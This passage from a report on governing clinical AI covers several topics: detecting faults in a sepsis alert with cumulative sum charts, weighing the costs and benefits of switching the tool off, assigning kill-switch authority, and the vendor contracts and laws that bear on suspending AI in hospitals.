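S crosses the warning limit on day 5 and the stop limit on day 6, the third day of the fault. None of the three counts is extraordinary by itself. After the change, S rises by an average of 0.4055 × 30 − 10 = 2.16 a day, so it takes 6 ÷ 2.16, or about 3 days, to reach the stop limit.

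### Delay against false alarms

S will sometimes reach 6 when nothing is wrong. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives a lower bound of *e* to the power *h* on the average time to such a false alarm. With the threshold *h* set to 6, the bound is about 403 observations, or 403 days for a daily count.

The bound follows from a property of likelihood ratios. Suppose that S is at zero and the feature is working normally. If we multiply the daily ratios together from that point, the expected value of the product stays at 1 however long we continue. S is the logarithm of this product, so it reaches 6 when the product reaches 403. A quantity that is never negative and whose expected value stays at 1 has at most a 1 in 403 chance of ever getting that high. Each fresh start from zero therefore has at most that chance of ending in a false alarm. A false alarm then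 takes at least 403 starts on average, and each start lasts at least one day. In this example, the real average is several times longer than the bound.

Raising *h* is a favourable trade-off because it makes false alarms much rarer for a small increase in delay. Going from 3 to 6 doubles the delay from about 1.4 days to 2.8, but raises the guaranteed average time between false alarms from 20 days to 403. At 9, the delay is only about 4 days, and the guaranteed average is more than 8,000 days. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) gives the general rule that, when false alarms are rare, the delay is roughly the logarithm of the average time between them, divided by the average daily rise in S after the fault.

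In theory, no method offers a better trade-off between false alarms and detection delay than the cumulative sum chart. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), the mathematician Gary Lorden proposed in 1971 to compare methods with the same average time to a false alarm by their worst-case average delay, and the cumulative sum chart was found to have the shortest.

That result assumes that the hospital knows both distributions, but real alerts may bunch together during a flu outbreak and drop at weekends, so false alarms could come more often than the bound allows. The hospital can correct for some of this by basing the expected count on the day of the week and the number of patients. It also has to choose which change to look for. Prathapan, a research fellow at the FDA, has presented a tool called AIM-CU that starts from the false-alarm rate the user will accept, then computes the chart's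 settings and estimates the delay.

A chart designed to detect a rise in alerts will not detect a fall, so the hospital needs a second chart, for example one tuned to a drop from 20 alerts a day to 10. Its daily ratio is 10 − 0.693*x*, where *x* is the number of alerts that day. A day with no alerts adds 10, which is enough to cross the stop limit, so a complete outage would set off the alarm at the first daily count. Staff may not report such an outage for days.

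### Counting missed cases

The hospital can use the same method for missed cases, with one observation for each patient who has sepsis. The feature normally misses 20% of these cases, and after the unit change it misses 50%. A missed case adds ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.916 to S, and a caught case adds ln(0.5/0.8) = −0.470. When half of the cases are missed, S rises by an average of 0.223 per case, so it reaches 6 after about 27 cases, or about 7 days at 4 cases a day.

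The guaranteed average between false alarms is again at least 403 observations, but each observation is now a sepsis case, and there are several a day, so the guarantee covers only about 100 days. The same limit can therefore allow much more frequent false alarms for a measurement with several observations a day than for a daily count.

The hospital also has to wait for the diagnoses. If reviewers take two weeks to confirm whether a patient had sepsis, the 27th case occurs after about 7 days but isn't confirmed until about day 21. By then the faulty feature has missed about 25 more patients than it normally would. Staff monitoring the alert count would have detected the fault after three or four extra missed cases. The slower chart is still worth having because some faults increase missed cases without changing the number of alerts.

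### When alerts change the labels

The labels may be wrong as well as late. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens when clinicians act on a model's predictions. If an alert leads to early treatment that prevents the condition, the alert looks like a false alarm in the record, so the model appears less accurate as its alerts prevent more cases.

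Suppose the hospital measured its 20% miss rate in silent mode, before anyone saw the alerts. After launch, early treatment prevents sepsis in half of the 3.2 patients a day whom the feature correctly flags. The hospital then records 2.4 cases a day, of which the feature caught 1.6 and missed 0.8, so the miss rate appears to have risen from 20% to 33%. At 33%, the average step in the missed-case chart is almost zero, so S is likely to reach the stop limit by chance within a month or two. The lead would then get an alarm even though the feature was working as intended.

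Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. In Bern, doctors ordered a lactate test within four hours in 74% of cases after a BEACON alarm, compared with 60% at other times. Noori and colleagues point out that the patients may simply have been getting visibly worse. But if alarms do lead to more testing, staff will find more disease in the patients the model flags and less in those it misses.

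Hospitals could monitor only the patients who didn't get the extra treatment, since it hasn't altered their outcomes. But most of them have low scores, so the model's overall accuracy among them can be misleading. Feng and colleagues instead compare patients with the same predicted risk and check whether the share who fall ill has changed. They show that this works if treatment depends only on information the hospital has recorded. It can also work if clinicians use unrecorded information, as long as the resulting bias stays constant.

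Even this method is slower when clinicians rely heavily on the model. In one simulation by Feng and colleagues, clinicians treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. When the model became inaccurate mainly for high-risk patients, the chart took much longer to detect the problem because hardly any of those patients were left untreated. Feng and colleagues mention randomly withholding recommendations for some patients, where this is ethical, to get better data.

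### Alarms in practice

There is little evidence yet on how quickly such charts detect real faults in working hospitals. The study by Luis and colleagues comes fairly close to providing it, though it ran two commercial products on stored X-rays rather than on live patients. For each finding a product could report, such as a mass in the chest, one chart was designed to detect a doubling of the odds of a positive result and another a halving. The team set the limits by simulation so that each chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm.

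The charts signalled a change for three findings with one product and one finding with the other. At a 5% false-alarm rate, about one chart in 20 will signal by chance, and the team did not correct for the number of charts, so some of these signals may be false alarms. Because the study had no known fault to detect, it could not measure detection delays.

It did show that a hospital can easily lose the evidence. The platform deleted its raw data after 30 days, and the team extracted the second trust's data too late to analyse the inputs and outputs there. In the running example, the missed-case alarm comes about 21 days after the fault begins. Under the same deletion rule, staff would then have about nine days to save the records from the fault's first day.

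Feng and colleagues included false alarms and delays in their simulations. They aimed for a 10% chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period. The rate was higher when the hospital had little earlier data to show what was normal. It was also higher, at 19% to 24%, for one type of model that the simulated hospital kept retraining, because the retrained versions were never perfectly calibrated.

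Retraining also delayed true alarms. After a large change, the median alarm came 80 patients later than for a fixed model. After a small change, the chart raised an alarm in fewer than half of the runs, often because retraining had repaired the model first. A late alarm is not necessarily bad in that case, but a hospital that lets its model update itself can't use delays calculated for a fixed one.

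The method was also tested on real records from a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. The chart for the version that was not retrained raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic, while a continually retrained version stayed well calibrated.

### Failures in one group of patients

A model can fail badly for some patients while its average performance hardly changes. Suppose patients over 80 account for one of the running example's four daily sepsis cases. If the feature's miss rate rises from 20% to 50% for them but stays at 20% for everyone else, the overall miss rate is 27.5%. At that rate, the average step in the overall chart is still negative, so S keeps falling back to zero and may not trigger an alarm for a very long time.

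A separate chart for patients over 80 would find the fault after about 27 of their cases, which takes 27 days instead of 7 because there is only one such case a day. Detection is always slower for small groups. Adding charts for more groups also increases false alarms, which can come ten times as often with ten charts. The hospital can compensate by raising *h* by ln 10, or about 2.3, but the chart for patients over 80 would then need about 37 days to find the fault.

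In a MedLog pilot in New York, Noori and colleagues logged 2.9 million predictions from an Epic model that estimates whether patients will miss an appointment. It predicted that 31.7% of patients would miss evening appointments, but 58.5% did. These appointments made up only 0.07% of the predictions, so even an error this large would barely affect the average. They also had a different mix of services, with a much larger share for women's health than at other times of day.

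In Bern, BEACON predicted circulatory failure less accurately for women (0.81) than for men (0.87), on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The team tracked this gap in 18-day periods with a cumulative sum chart. In early February 2026 the gap jumped to 0.31, and the chart briefly reached 0.231, above its warning limit of 0.225. The team thinks the cause was probably the small number of patients in each period. The whole pilot included only 64 women.

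That alarm was a reasonable use of a warning limit. Someone should look into a sudden gap between men and women, but a few unusual patients would be weak grounds for switching off the recommendations. For small groups, hospitals may do better to review individual missed cases than to wait for a chart to show a problem.

### Language models

A cumulative sum chart detects a change from normal. If a language model has invented a detail in one in 50 summaries since launch, that rate is normal and will never trigger an alarm. The Health Sector Coordinating Council contrasts gradual drift, which statistics can detect, with invented content, which can appear unpredictably in any single answer.

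Hospitals therefore need a fixed limit on the error rate as well as a chart, and people to check a random sample of the output against the patient's record. A chart is still useful for detecting sudden changes, such as those after the vendor replaces the underlying model or someone edits its standing instructions. The council wants hospitals to control and record changes to those instructions as they would for any other setting, which also makes it easier to see what happened just before errors increased.

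Asking a model the same question repeatedly can reveal some unreliable answers without a human check. At San Diego, a language model reads patients' notes to check whether the hospital met a national standard for sepsis care, and the software asks it the same questions several times. Noori and colleagues found that pairs of answers agreed 95.4% of the time on average. Agreement was almost perfect for facts that the notes state plainly, such as pregnancy, but only 86.4% for whether the patient had an infection. A hospital could chart agreement over time, as it could a count of alerts, and look for a fall. This wouldn't catch a model that gives the same wrong answer every time.

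In May 2026, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) described a related method for brain scans. A monitor estimates how uncertain an AI's reading of each scan is and warns the radiologist when confidence is low. The warning helps a clinician decide whether to override that result, but it is more useful for the designated lead to know how many of the day's scans triggered a warning.

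## When off is safer than on

When an alarm suggests that the recommendation feature has changed, the designated lead still has to judge whether patients would be better off without it, by comparing care with the faulty AI to care in data-display-only mode. Comparing the AI with perfection would be misleading, because even a working feature misses some cases. It would also be a mistake to keep a faulty feature just because it still helps some patients.

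### Net benefit

In the running example, switching off the faulty feature means 0.2 more missed cases a day and 22 fewer false alarms. To weigh one against the other, the hospital needs a common scale. *Net benefit* counts true positives and subtracts false positives, with each false positive weighted by how much harm it does relative to a missed case. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, which applies the measure to screening for opioid misuse, gives the formula:

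net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × p/(1 − p)

In the example, TP is the number of patients with sepsis who get a work-up, FP is the number without sepsis who get one, and n is the number of patients scored. The hospital chooses p, the risk of sepsis at which a work-up is only just worth starting.

Suppose the hospital sets p at 5%. Among 100 patients with exactly that risk, 5 have sepsis and 95 don't. If a work-up is only just worth starting for this group, the benefit to the 5 must equal the harm to the 95, so catching one case is worth 19 unnecessary work-ups. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* uses the same conversion for heart patients. Choosing p is a value judgement, and *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* notes that patients and clinicians can differ about it.

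The table assumes that every alert leads to a work-up and that clinicians who rely on alerts find no other cases.

| | True positives a day | False positives a day | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working AI | 3.2 | 16.8 | 0.0116 |
| Faulty AI | 2 | 28 | 0.0026 |
| Recommendations off | 1.8 | 6 | 0.0074 |

For the working AI, the calculation is 3.2/200 − 16.8/200 × 1/19 = 0.0116. The working AI does better than clinicians alone, who do better than the faulty AI.

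Analysts usually compare a model with two policies, treating everyone and treating no one, and in the opioid study a model counts as clinically valuable if it beats both. The faulty sepsis feature beats both working up all 200 patients, which has a net benefit of −0.0316, and working up nobody, which has a net benefit of zero. But a hospital that switches off its alerts would do neither, because its clinicians would use their own judgement, so a model can pass the usual test and still be worth switching off.

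### The break-even probability

Multiplying net benefit by the 200 patients gives a daily total in *true-case equivalents*, where one unit is the value of starting a work-up on one patient who has sepsis. The totals are 2.32 for the working AI, 0.53 for the faulty AI and 1.48 with recommendations off. Switching off gains about 0.96 a day if the fault is real and loses about 0.83 a day if the AI was working.

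The lead rarely knows which of these is true. If q is the probability of a real fault, switching off pays when

q × 0.96 > (1 − q) × 0.83

which means when q is above about 46%. The lead doesn't need to be sure, or even to think a fault more likely than not.

This probability depends on how often faults occur as well as how often the alert chart gives false alarms. Suppose faults like the unit change happen once a year, and the chart's stop limit produces a false alarm every 403 days, the worst case under its guarantee. Then about 52% of alarms are real, just above the break-even point. If such faults happen only once every five years, the figure falls to 18%, and the lead needs more evidence, which a glance at the day's creatinine values could provide.

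### How the answer changes

The 46% figure depends heavily on its assumptions. The table changes them one at a time, except in the sixth row, which combines the changes from the previous two rows.

| Assumption | Gain if the fault is real | Loss if it isn't | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.96 | 0.83 | 46% |
| p is 2% | 0.25 | 1.18 | 83% |
| p is 10% | 2.24 | 0.20 | 8% |
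| Clinicians also look for cases the AI missed | 0.33 | 0.90 | 73% |
| Nurses dismiss half of the false alarms | 0.22 | 1.27 | 85% |
| Clinicians do both | −0.41 | 1.34 | None |
| The faulty AI misses every case | 3.06 | 0.83 | 21% |

When p is 2%, the hospital accepts 49 unnecessary work-ups to catch one case, so false alarms matter less and it should tolerate an AI that raises many of them for longer. At 10%, it accepts only 9. Above about 11.5%, even the working feature does worse than clinicians alone, so the hospital should reconsider whether to have it at all.

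The fourth row shows the result if clinicians still use their own judgement on patients without an alert. They catch 45% of the cases the AI misses, as they would with recommendations off, and start unnecessary work-ups at their usual rate. The fifth row shows the result if nurses recognise half of the false alarms and never dismiss a real case. Each behaviour makes the faulty AI less harmful. With both, the faulty AI is more useful than no alerts, so switching it off would be a mistake even if the fault were certain.

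That is probably too optimistic. Nurses who receive 28 false alarms a day may start to dismiss real ones, and a doctor who sees no alert may be less likely to suspect sepsis. Most wards probably fall somewhere between the first row and the sixth, so it is important to find out, before an emergency, how staff actually use the alerts.

The result depends less on how well clinicians perform without the AI. If they still start 6 unnecessary work-ups a day, they need to catch only 21% of sepsis cases to do better than the faulty AI under the original assumptions, and the example assumes they catch 45%.

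A surge in alerts alone may not justify switching off the recommendations. If the feature sent 30 alerts a day but still caught 80% of sepsis cases, its total would be 1.79, better than the 1.48 with recommendations off. At 30 alerts a day, switching off is better only if the feature catches fewer than about 73% of cases. A lead who sees alerts jump should therefore quickly check whether the AI is also missing cases, as it is in the running example.

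### What patients lose when a useful tool stops

The harm from switching a tool off by mistake depends on how much it was helping, which is unknown for most products. *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) reports that only 34 of 1,357 AI devices authorised by the FDA were linked to registered prospective trials. Only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission.

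Some of the best evidence comes from Kaiser Permanente in Northern California, which introduced alerts for deteriorating patients at 19 hospitals between 2016 and 2019. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, 2020) compared hospitals that had the alerts with those still waiting for them. A model scored patients every hour, and remote nurses reviewed anyone with at least an 8% risk of deteriorating within 12 hours. If concerned, they contacted a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, who assessed the patient and called the doctor.

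The study covered 43,949 hospital stays in which a patient reached the alert threshold. After adjustment for how ill the patients were and other differences, the risk of death within 30 days was 16% lower where the alerts were active (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). Escobar estimated that this avoided 520 deaths a year (range 209 to 831). If the alerts caused the whole reduction, switching them off by mistake would lead to about one more death every two weeks at each hospital.

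The model caught 49% of deteriorations at that threshold, almost the same as the faulty sepsis feature's 50%. A tool that misses half its cases can still be worth keeping if staff would find fewer without it.

The alerts may not explain all of the drop in mortality, because the programme also brought in dedicated rapid-response nurses, staff training and standard procedures for palliative care. Escobar found no clear change in treatment that would explain the drop and could not rule out a broader change in hospital culture. If the extra nurses accounted for most of the benefit, switching off the model would do less harm, provided the nurses had another way to find patients who needed them.

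TREWS is a sepsis alert used at five US hospitals. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied 6,877 patients with sepsis whom it had flagged. Patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours were about 19% less likely to die in hospital than the rest. But the alerts were on for both groups, so the study doesn't show how many patients would have died if the hospitals had switched TREWS off.

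A before-and-after study of COMPOSER in San Diego found that deaths from sepsis were 17% lower, in relative terms, than the study's statistical model predicted they would have been without COMPOSER's alerts. Other changes at the hospital during the same period could have contributed to the difference.

*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed nine studies of AI in live use, including these three. Care usually became faster or more thorough. Four studies reported fewer deaths, but only one was a randomised trial, and its effect was concentrated in patients the algorithm had classed as high risk.

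One of the randomised trials in the review tested a sepsis flag that also notified a pharmacist. Among 598 emergency patients with sepsis, those in the AI group received antibiotics after 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours under standard care. They also spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 under standard care. This suggests that switching off a good sepsis tool, even briefly, could harm patients, though the trial took place at a single hospital.

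Other studies found smaller or less certain effects. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* covers a sepsis trial that found no material effect and a study of CHARTwatch, a Canadian system that warns of deterioration. That study compared changes on general medical wards with changes on specialist wards that had no alerts, and the result was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

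A 2026 study of the Epic Deterioration Index covered 11 New Jersey hospitals. Callahan (2026), a reporter for News 12, writes that 23.1% of high-risk patients died in hospital before the hospitals introduced the system and 18.6% afterwards. The odds of death fell by 24%, or 18% after adjusting for patients' risk. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* attributes the fall to a combination of staff education, alerts and automatic calls to response teams. Stephen O'Mahony, one of the study's senior authors, said the algorithm did not produce the benefit by itself.

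The evidence for language models is weaker. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Kenyan clinics to work with or without an AI that checked their notes. Clinical officers hold a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The trial ran from April to July 2025 and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer models have since surpassed.

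Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. The two groups had different mixes of clinics. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial didn't establish a benefit. Reviewers rated the AI group's diagnoses, notes and treatment plans more highly.

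The officers also left much of the advice unused. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the AI had raised its most serious warning, and judged its advice safe or mostly safe in 92% of them. The officers followed it fully in only 20% and partly in another 57%. Hospitals estimating the harm from switching off should check how often staff follow the advice, because patients lose little when staff stop receiving advice they weren't following.

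An average can still hide a large loss for one patient. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a clinician named Njeri credits the Kenyan tool with prompting her to refer a child whose heart problem she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the child may need surgery.

### Stop first or investigate first

On the precautionary view, a hospital that suspects a dangerous fault should stop the AI first and investigate afterwards, because nobody knows at the start how bad a new fault is. If the switch-off is a mistake, patients lose only the benefit the working tool was providing, whereas a fault can be much worse than expected. If the sepsis feature still sent 30 alerts a day but missed every case, the break-even probability would be only 21%. A dosing tool could harm patients directly by recommending an overdose.

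Switching off the recommendations can also cause deaths. If the Kaiser estimate is even roughly right, some patients survive because of an alert, and a needless switch-off would put them at risk. These patients would be hard to identify afterwards, whereas harm from a wrong recommendation leaves a clear record. A hospital is more likely to be blamed for the harm it can see, so it may be too willing to switch the recommendations off.

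In the running example, switching the feature off at the slightest doubt would do more harm than good. Suppose the lead switched it off for a day whenever the alert count crossed its warning limit. Under the chart's guarantee, this could happen by chance as often as every 20 days, or 18 times a year, which would lose about 15 true-case equivalents. The lead would catch a real fault about 1.4 days sooner than by waiting for the stop limit, but with one fault a year, that would gain only 1.3 true-case equivalents. The policy would still lose more than it gained if false warnings were five times rarer.

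The precautionary view is more convincing when the AI's mistakes can injure patients directly and clinicians can easily do the task themselves. This is often true of dosing advice, since a pharmacist can work out the dose. The view is less convincing for an alert that flags patients nobody is monitoring.

The Health Sector Coordinating Council asks hospitals to classify each AI system by its impact on safety, from low to critical. Automated dosing recommendations rank as high, and AI-controlled ventilators and insulin pumps rank as critical. These classes are a poor guide to when stopping should be the first step, because they mainly describe the harm if the AI fails. Stopping a ventilator without a replacement, for example, could kill the patient within minutes.

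### Reversibility and the time to investigate

A kill switch is easy to reverse in the software, but a hospital may need days to check the feature and approve its return. If the alarm was false, patients go without a working tool during that time. A lead who investigates first exposes patients to a possible fault only until the investigation ends.

Suppose the investigation takes D days and restoration takes another R days. Stopping first is better when

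q × 0.96 × D > (1 − q) × 0.83 × (D + R)

If the hospital can restore the feature immediately, R is zero and the break-even probability is still 46%. With a one-day restoration, it depends on how long the investigation takes:

| Time to investigate | Probability of a fault needed to stop first |
|---|---|
| One hour | 96% |
| One day | 63% |
| Two weeks | 48% |

If an engineer can check the laboratory units within an hour, the lead should usually wait for the answer. Leaving a faulty feature on for that hour does only about 0.04 true-case equivalents of harm. If the answer depends on two weeks of case reviews, waiting could do about 13 true-case equivalents of harm, so the lead has to act on the evidence available. Even an hour may be too long to wait if the tool could cause a fatal overdose.

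Switching off the recommendations before investigating is harder to justify when restoring them is slow. If the investigation takes a day but restoration takes six, the lead needs to be about 86% sure there is a fault. A hospital that prepares its tests and approvals in advance can justify switching off on weaker evidence.

Switching a tool back on may be easier than reversing the harm to patients while it was off. If sepsis alerts are off for a few hours, clinicians can miss the chance to treat someone in time. Other delays matter less. Taj and colleagues include a trial, at 45 primary care sites, of an AI that looks for weak heart function in electrocardiograms (ECGs). The AI raised the share of patients with a new diagnosis from 1.6% to 2.1%. If a clinic paused this tool for a week, it could keep the ECGs and run them through the repaired model later, and most of the patients would get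 the same diagnosis a little late.

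## Who may switch it off, and what the rules require

Deciding whether to switch off the recommendations is useless if nobody has the authority to do it. In February 2026, a man fell on an escalator in a station near Boston and got caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none pressed the marked stop button, though anyone was allowed to. He died ten days later. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) uses the case to argue that stopping a machine depends on people and institutions as well as on a working button.

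Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, also studied 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm, which two language models had classified. In 972 of them, nothing stopped the AI. In 340 of these, a stop was available but nobody used it, and in another 506 the technology existed but nobody had the legal authority to require its use. The other 126 needed technology that didn't yet exist.

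This breakdown is a poor guide to hospitals because many of the incidents involved deepfakes and misinformation, and the coding rules counted AI-generated content spread through platforms as a legal gap. Of the 64 cases where the harm was physical and a stop was possible but absent, 51 lacked the technology to stop the system, so a hospital needs a working switch as well as a person who will use it.

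### Owners, leads and night cover

| Role | Who might hold it | Task in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Designated lead | A senior clinician or duty manager | Decides whether to switch off |
| Clinical owner | A clinician who knows the work the tool affects | Advises on what patients would lose |
| Technical owner | Someone in the hospital's IT department | Checks the data and confirms that the advice has stopped |
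| Vendor | The company that supplies the tool | Investigates and repairs the fault |
| Governance team | Staff who don't run the tool | Reviews the decision afterwards |

Joyce and colleagues held a workshop and interviews with health systems, developers and regulators, and concluded that it is often unclear who is accountable for an individual AI tool. They recommend two owners for each tool. The clinical owner, whom they call the business owner or champion, understands the clinical work, and the technical owner understands the software. A hospital that buys its AI still needs its own technical owner, and some health systems appoint someone from the IT staff. A separate governance team should oversee the owners and, if possible, include neither of them.

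The paper also advises hospitals to name the person accountable for final safety decisions, and to reassign the role when that person changes jobs. But the accountable person may be an executive who is off duty when the alerts go wrong, so the hospital has to give someone on duty the authority to switch them off. The clinical owner isn't always the best choice, because someone who championed a tool may be slow to believe it is harming patients.

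Duke Health in North Carolina gives every AI tool a clinical owner and a model owner. Staff can mark an ordinary safety report as involving AI. An AI clinical reviewer and a monitor from the governance team then investigate the event with the two owners, and serious events go to the AI governance leadership. This is a sensible way to find out what went wrong, but the hospital would still need someone who could switch a tool off within minutes.

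The Health Sector Coordinating Council's guide gives the job of switching off the AI to security or IT operations staff. The chief information security officer is accountable for using the kill switch in a security incident, and the chief medical officer is accountable when the problem is clinical safety. This works well for a cyberattack. But according to the council's June 1 announcement, *Health Sector Publishes Framework A.I. Cybersecurity Governance* (2026), the guide covers clinical safety only where it overlaps with cybersecurity.

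In the running example, IT staff could see that the laboratory had changed its units, but they couldn't judge how well the wards would find sepsis without alerts. For a fault like that, a clinician should decide whether to switch off the alerts, and IT staff should carry out the decision.

The council also lists the tool's owner, the privacy officer and the patient safety officer as people to consult. Reaching all three could take longer than fixing the fault, so the hospital's policy should allow the lead to act first and inform them afterwards.

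It makes sense to let only a few people switch off sepsis alerts and to give everyone else a quick way to reach those people. Anyone may stop an escalator because the danger is easy to see and stopping is generally safe, but neither is true of sepsis alerts.

Night cover is harder to arrange. Covering the role around the clock takes 14 twelve-hour shifts a week, or about five people working three shifts each. Few hospitals could justify a separate rota, so the authority will usually go to someone already on duty, such as the night nursing supervisor. The council suggests that hospitals with fewer than 200 beds assign AI governance to existing committees and appoint a liaison, but the liaison may be part-time, and one part-time person can't cover nights.

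A night supervisor won't know how each model works, so for each tool the hospital should provide a short list of triggers for switching it off, a note of what staff must do once the advice stops, and the technical owner's phone number. The hospital should give the authority to switch the tool off to a post on the rota as well as to a named person. Otherwise it could repeat the mistake of the hospital whose flu-vaccination alert stayed off because one employee was on leave.

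### One person or two

The council's guide requires any control that disables or pauses an AI system to have "role-based, multi-party authorization for high-impact actions", meaning that more than one authorised person must agree to them. The control must also use strong authentication, such as a password plus a code sent to a phone, and keep audit logs that nobody can alter.

The guide sets out the conditions in a passage about the accounts and keys that AI systems use, and it doesn't define a high-impact action. Elsewhere it recommends systems that staff can disable rapidly. A hospital therefore has to decide whether switching off sepsis alerts needs a second person.

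Strong authentication for the kill switch is worth a few seconds' delay. Perez warns that a system that obeys anyone who plausibly asks "can be commandeered as easily as halted", and an attacker with access to the switch could leave a hospital without sepsis alerts. The log lets staff check later exactly when the advice stopped.

Two people are less likely than one to switch off a working tool by mistake, but requiring a second approver adds delay. In the running example, leaving the faulty feature on loses 0.96 true-case equivalents a day, or 0.04 an hour. Switching off a working one loses 0.83 a day, or about 0.03 an hour. The table is based on the assumptions that the second person always judges correctly and that the hospital can reverse a mistaken switch-off at once.

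| Rule | Second person responds after | Loss if the fault is real | Loss if the AI was working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two must approve | 1 hour | 0.04 | 0 |
| One may act, the second reviews | 1 hour | 0 | 0.03 |
| Two must approve | 8 hours | 0.32 | 0 |
| One may act, the second reviews | 8 hours | 0 | 0.28 |

The choice of rule hardly matters for this feature if the second person responds quickly, but it matters more when nobody answers the phone until morning. If the lead is 80% sure of a fault, waiting eight hours for approval loses 0.26 on average, while acting alone loses 0.06. At 50%, the two rules are almost equal. The difference would be far greater for a dosing tool that might recommend a fatal overdose.

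This supports a rule that one person may switch the recommendations off but two must approve turning them back on. Staff usually have more time to check a repair than to stop a fault, and someone who wants the tool back may be too easily convinced that it is fixed. The second approver should preferably come from outside the team that made the repair.

In its guidance, the council also asks for more before a restart than before a stop, though it doesn't propose this rule. A return to service requires a known cause, a retested model and a clinical review. Perez found no law or standard that specifies who may authorise a return to service.

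However, the asymmetric rule makes it easier to switch a tool off in hospitals that may already be too willing to do so. If the second approver is away for a day, patients lose a day's benefit from a working tool. The second approver needs cover too, and the policy should allow a quick reversal when two people agree that the alarm was false. The governance team should review every use of the switch to see how often the leads were wrong.

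There are some kinds of AI that one person shouldn't be able to stop alone. For software that controls a ventilator, the council's requirement that more than one party be involved is reasonable unless a safe substitute takes over automatically.

### When the vendor controls the switch

Some hospitals can disable a recommendation feature in their own settings, while others have to ask the vendor. If a hospital depends on a vendor's support desk, its lead can decide to stop the tool but can't switch it off directly, so the hospital doesn't really have a kill switch.

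The council recommends that hospitals of every size ask vendors whether the customer can safely disable or bypass any AI that handles patients' personal data. Its shortlists of contract clauses don't include a right to switch the AI off, though the one for small hospitals includes a right to defer or roll back significant changes. A vendor's answer to a questionnaire may not be binding, so a hospital should put the right to disable the AI into the contract, with a time limit if the vendor has to act. The contract also shouldn't penalise the hospital for using that right.

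In its earlier guide on outside suppliers, the Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends several other terms:

- The hospital can delay or reject an update, and the vendor helps it roll back a bad one.
- The vendor gives notice of updates, for example 30 days for ordinary ones and 72 hours for security patches.
- The vendor takes part in investigating and recovering from incidents.
- The vendor has a documented way to return the model to a known good version or a safe mode.
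- Nothing in the contract limits the reporting of safety events to regulators.

The same guide tells hospitals to suspend an AI system if the risk of harm outweighs the benefit of keeping it on. The contract should leave that judgement to the hospital. A vendor sees the tool's performance across many customers but has a financial interest in keeping the tool in use.

The council's two guides differ on how fast vendors should report problems. The April 2026 guide sets a limit of 2 to 24 hours, but the May guide allows up to 72 hours for a compromised model or poisoned data. In 72 hours, the faulty feature in the running example would do almost 3 true-case equivalents of harm, so the shorter limit is better for clinical tools. The council acknowledges that some vendors insist on one-sided terms, and a small hospital may have little power to change them.

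A vendor or its supplier can also switch a tool off, even if the hospital wants to keep it. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its most capable models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Perez reports that Anthropic restored access in stages, finishing on July 1.

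A clinical product built on such a model could have lost its recommendations for more than two weeks, even if it was working well. The council advises hospitals to record which underlying model each clinical tool depends on, because several tools may stop at once.

### Binding rules and advice

The council uses "must" for its baseline requirements, but its guides are voluntary. Binding rules on switching off clinical AI are much more limited. They come mainly from the EU's AI Act, US law on medical devices and health records, and two safety standards for England's National Health Service (NHS). The US hospital accreditor and an industry coalition have added guidance.

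| Rule | Who it applies to | What it means for a switch-off | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Providers and users of high-risk AI | A built-in means of stopping, and a duty to suspend risky use | Law, but these duties apply from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| US device reporting rules | Manufacturers and hospitals | Reports of deaths and serious injuries | Binding |
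| FDA decision-support guidance | Mainly software developers | Explains which software is a medical device | Advice on how the FDA reads the law |
| US health IT certification | Developers of certified record systems | Limits who can activate decision support | Binding for certified products, with changes proposed |
| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Suppliers and NHS organisations in England | A hazard log and a responsible clinician | Mandatory |
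| Joint Commission and CHAI guidance | US healthcare organisations | Governance, monitoring and reporting | Advice |

Perez examined forty AI laws, standards and company policies and found binding requirements to stop in only seven. Just three provide for stopping a system in operation: the EU AI Act and laws in South Korea and Vietnam. Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident. Healthcare AI that was already running has 18 months to comply.

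### The EU AI Act

The provider, usually the company that develops the AI, is mainly responsible for Article 14's stop function, which must halt the system in a safe state. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring a designated lead.

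Under Article 26(5), a hospital must suspend its use of a high-risk system if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the national authority that supervises the market. The hospital doesn't have to prove a fault first, so a credible alarm could be enough.

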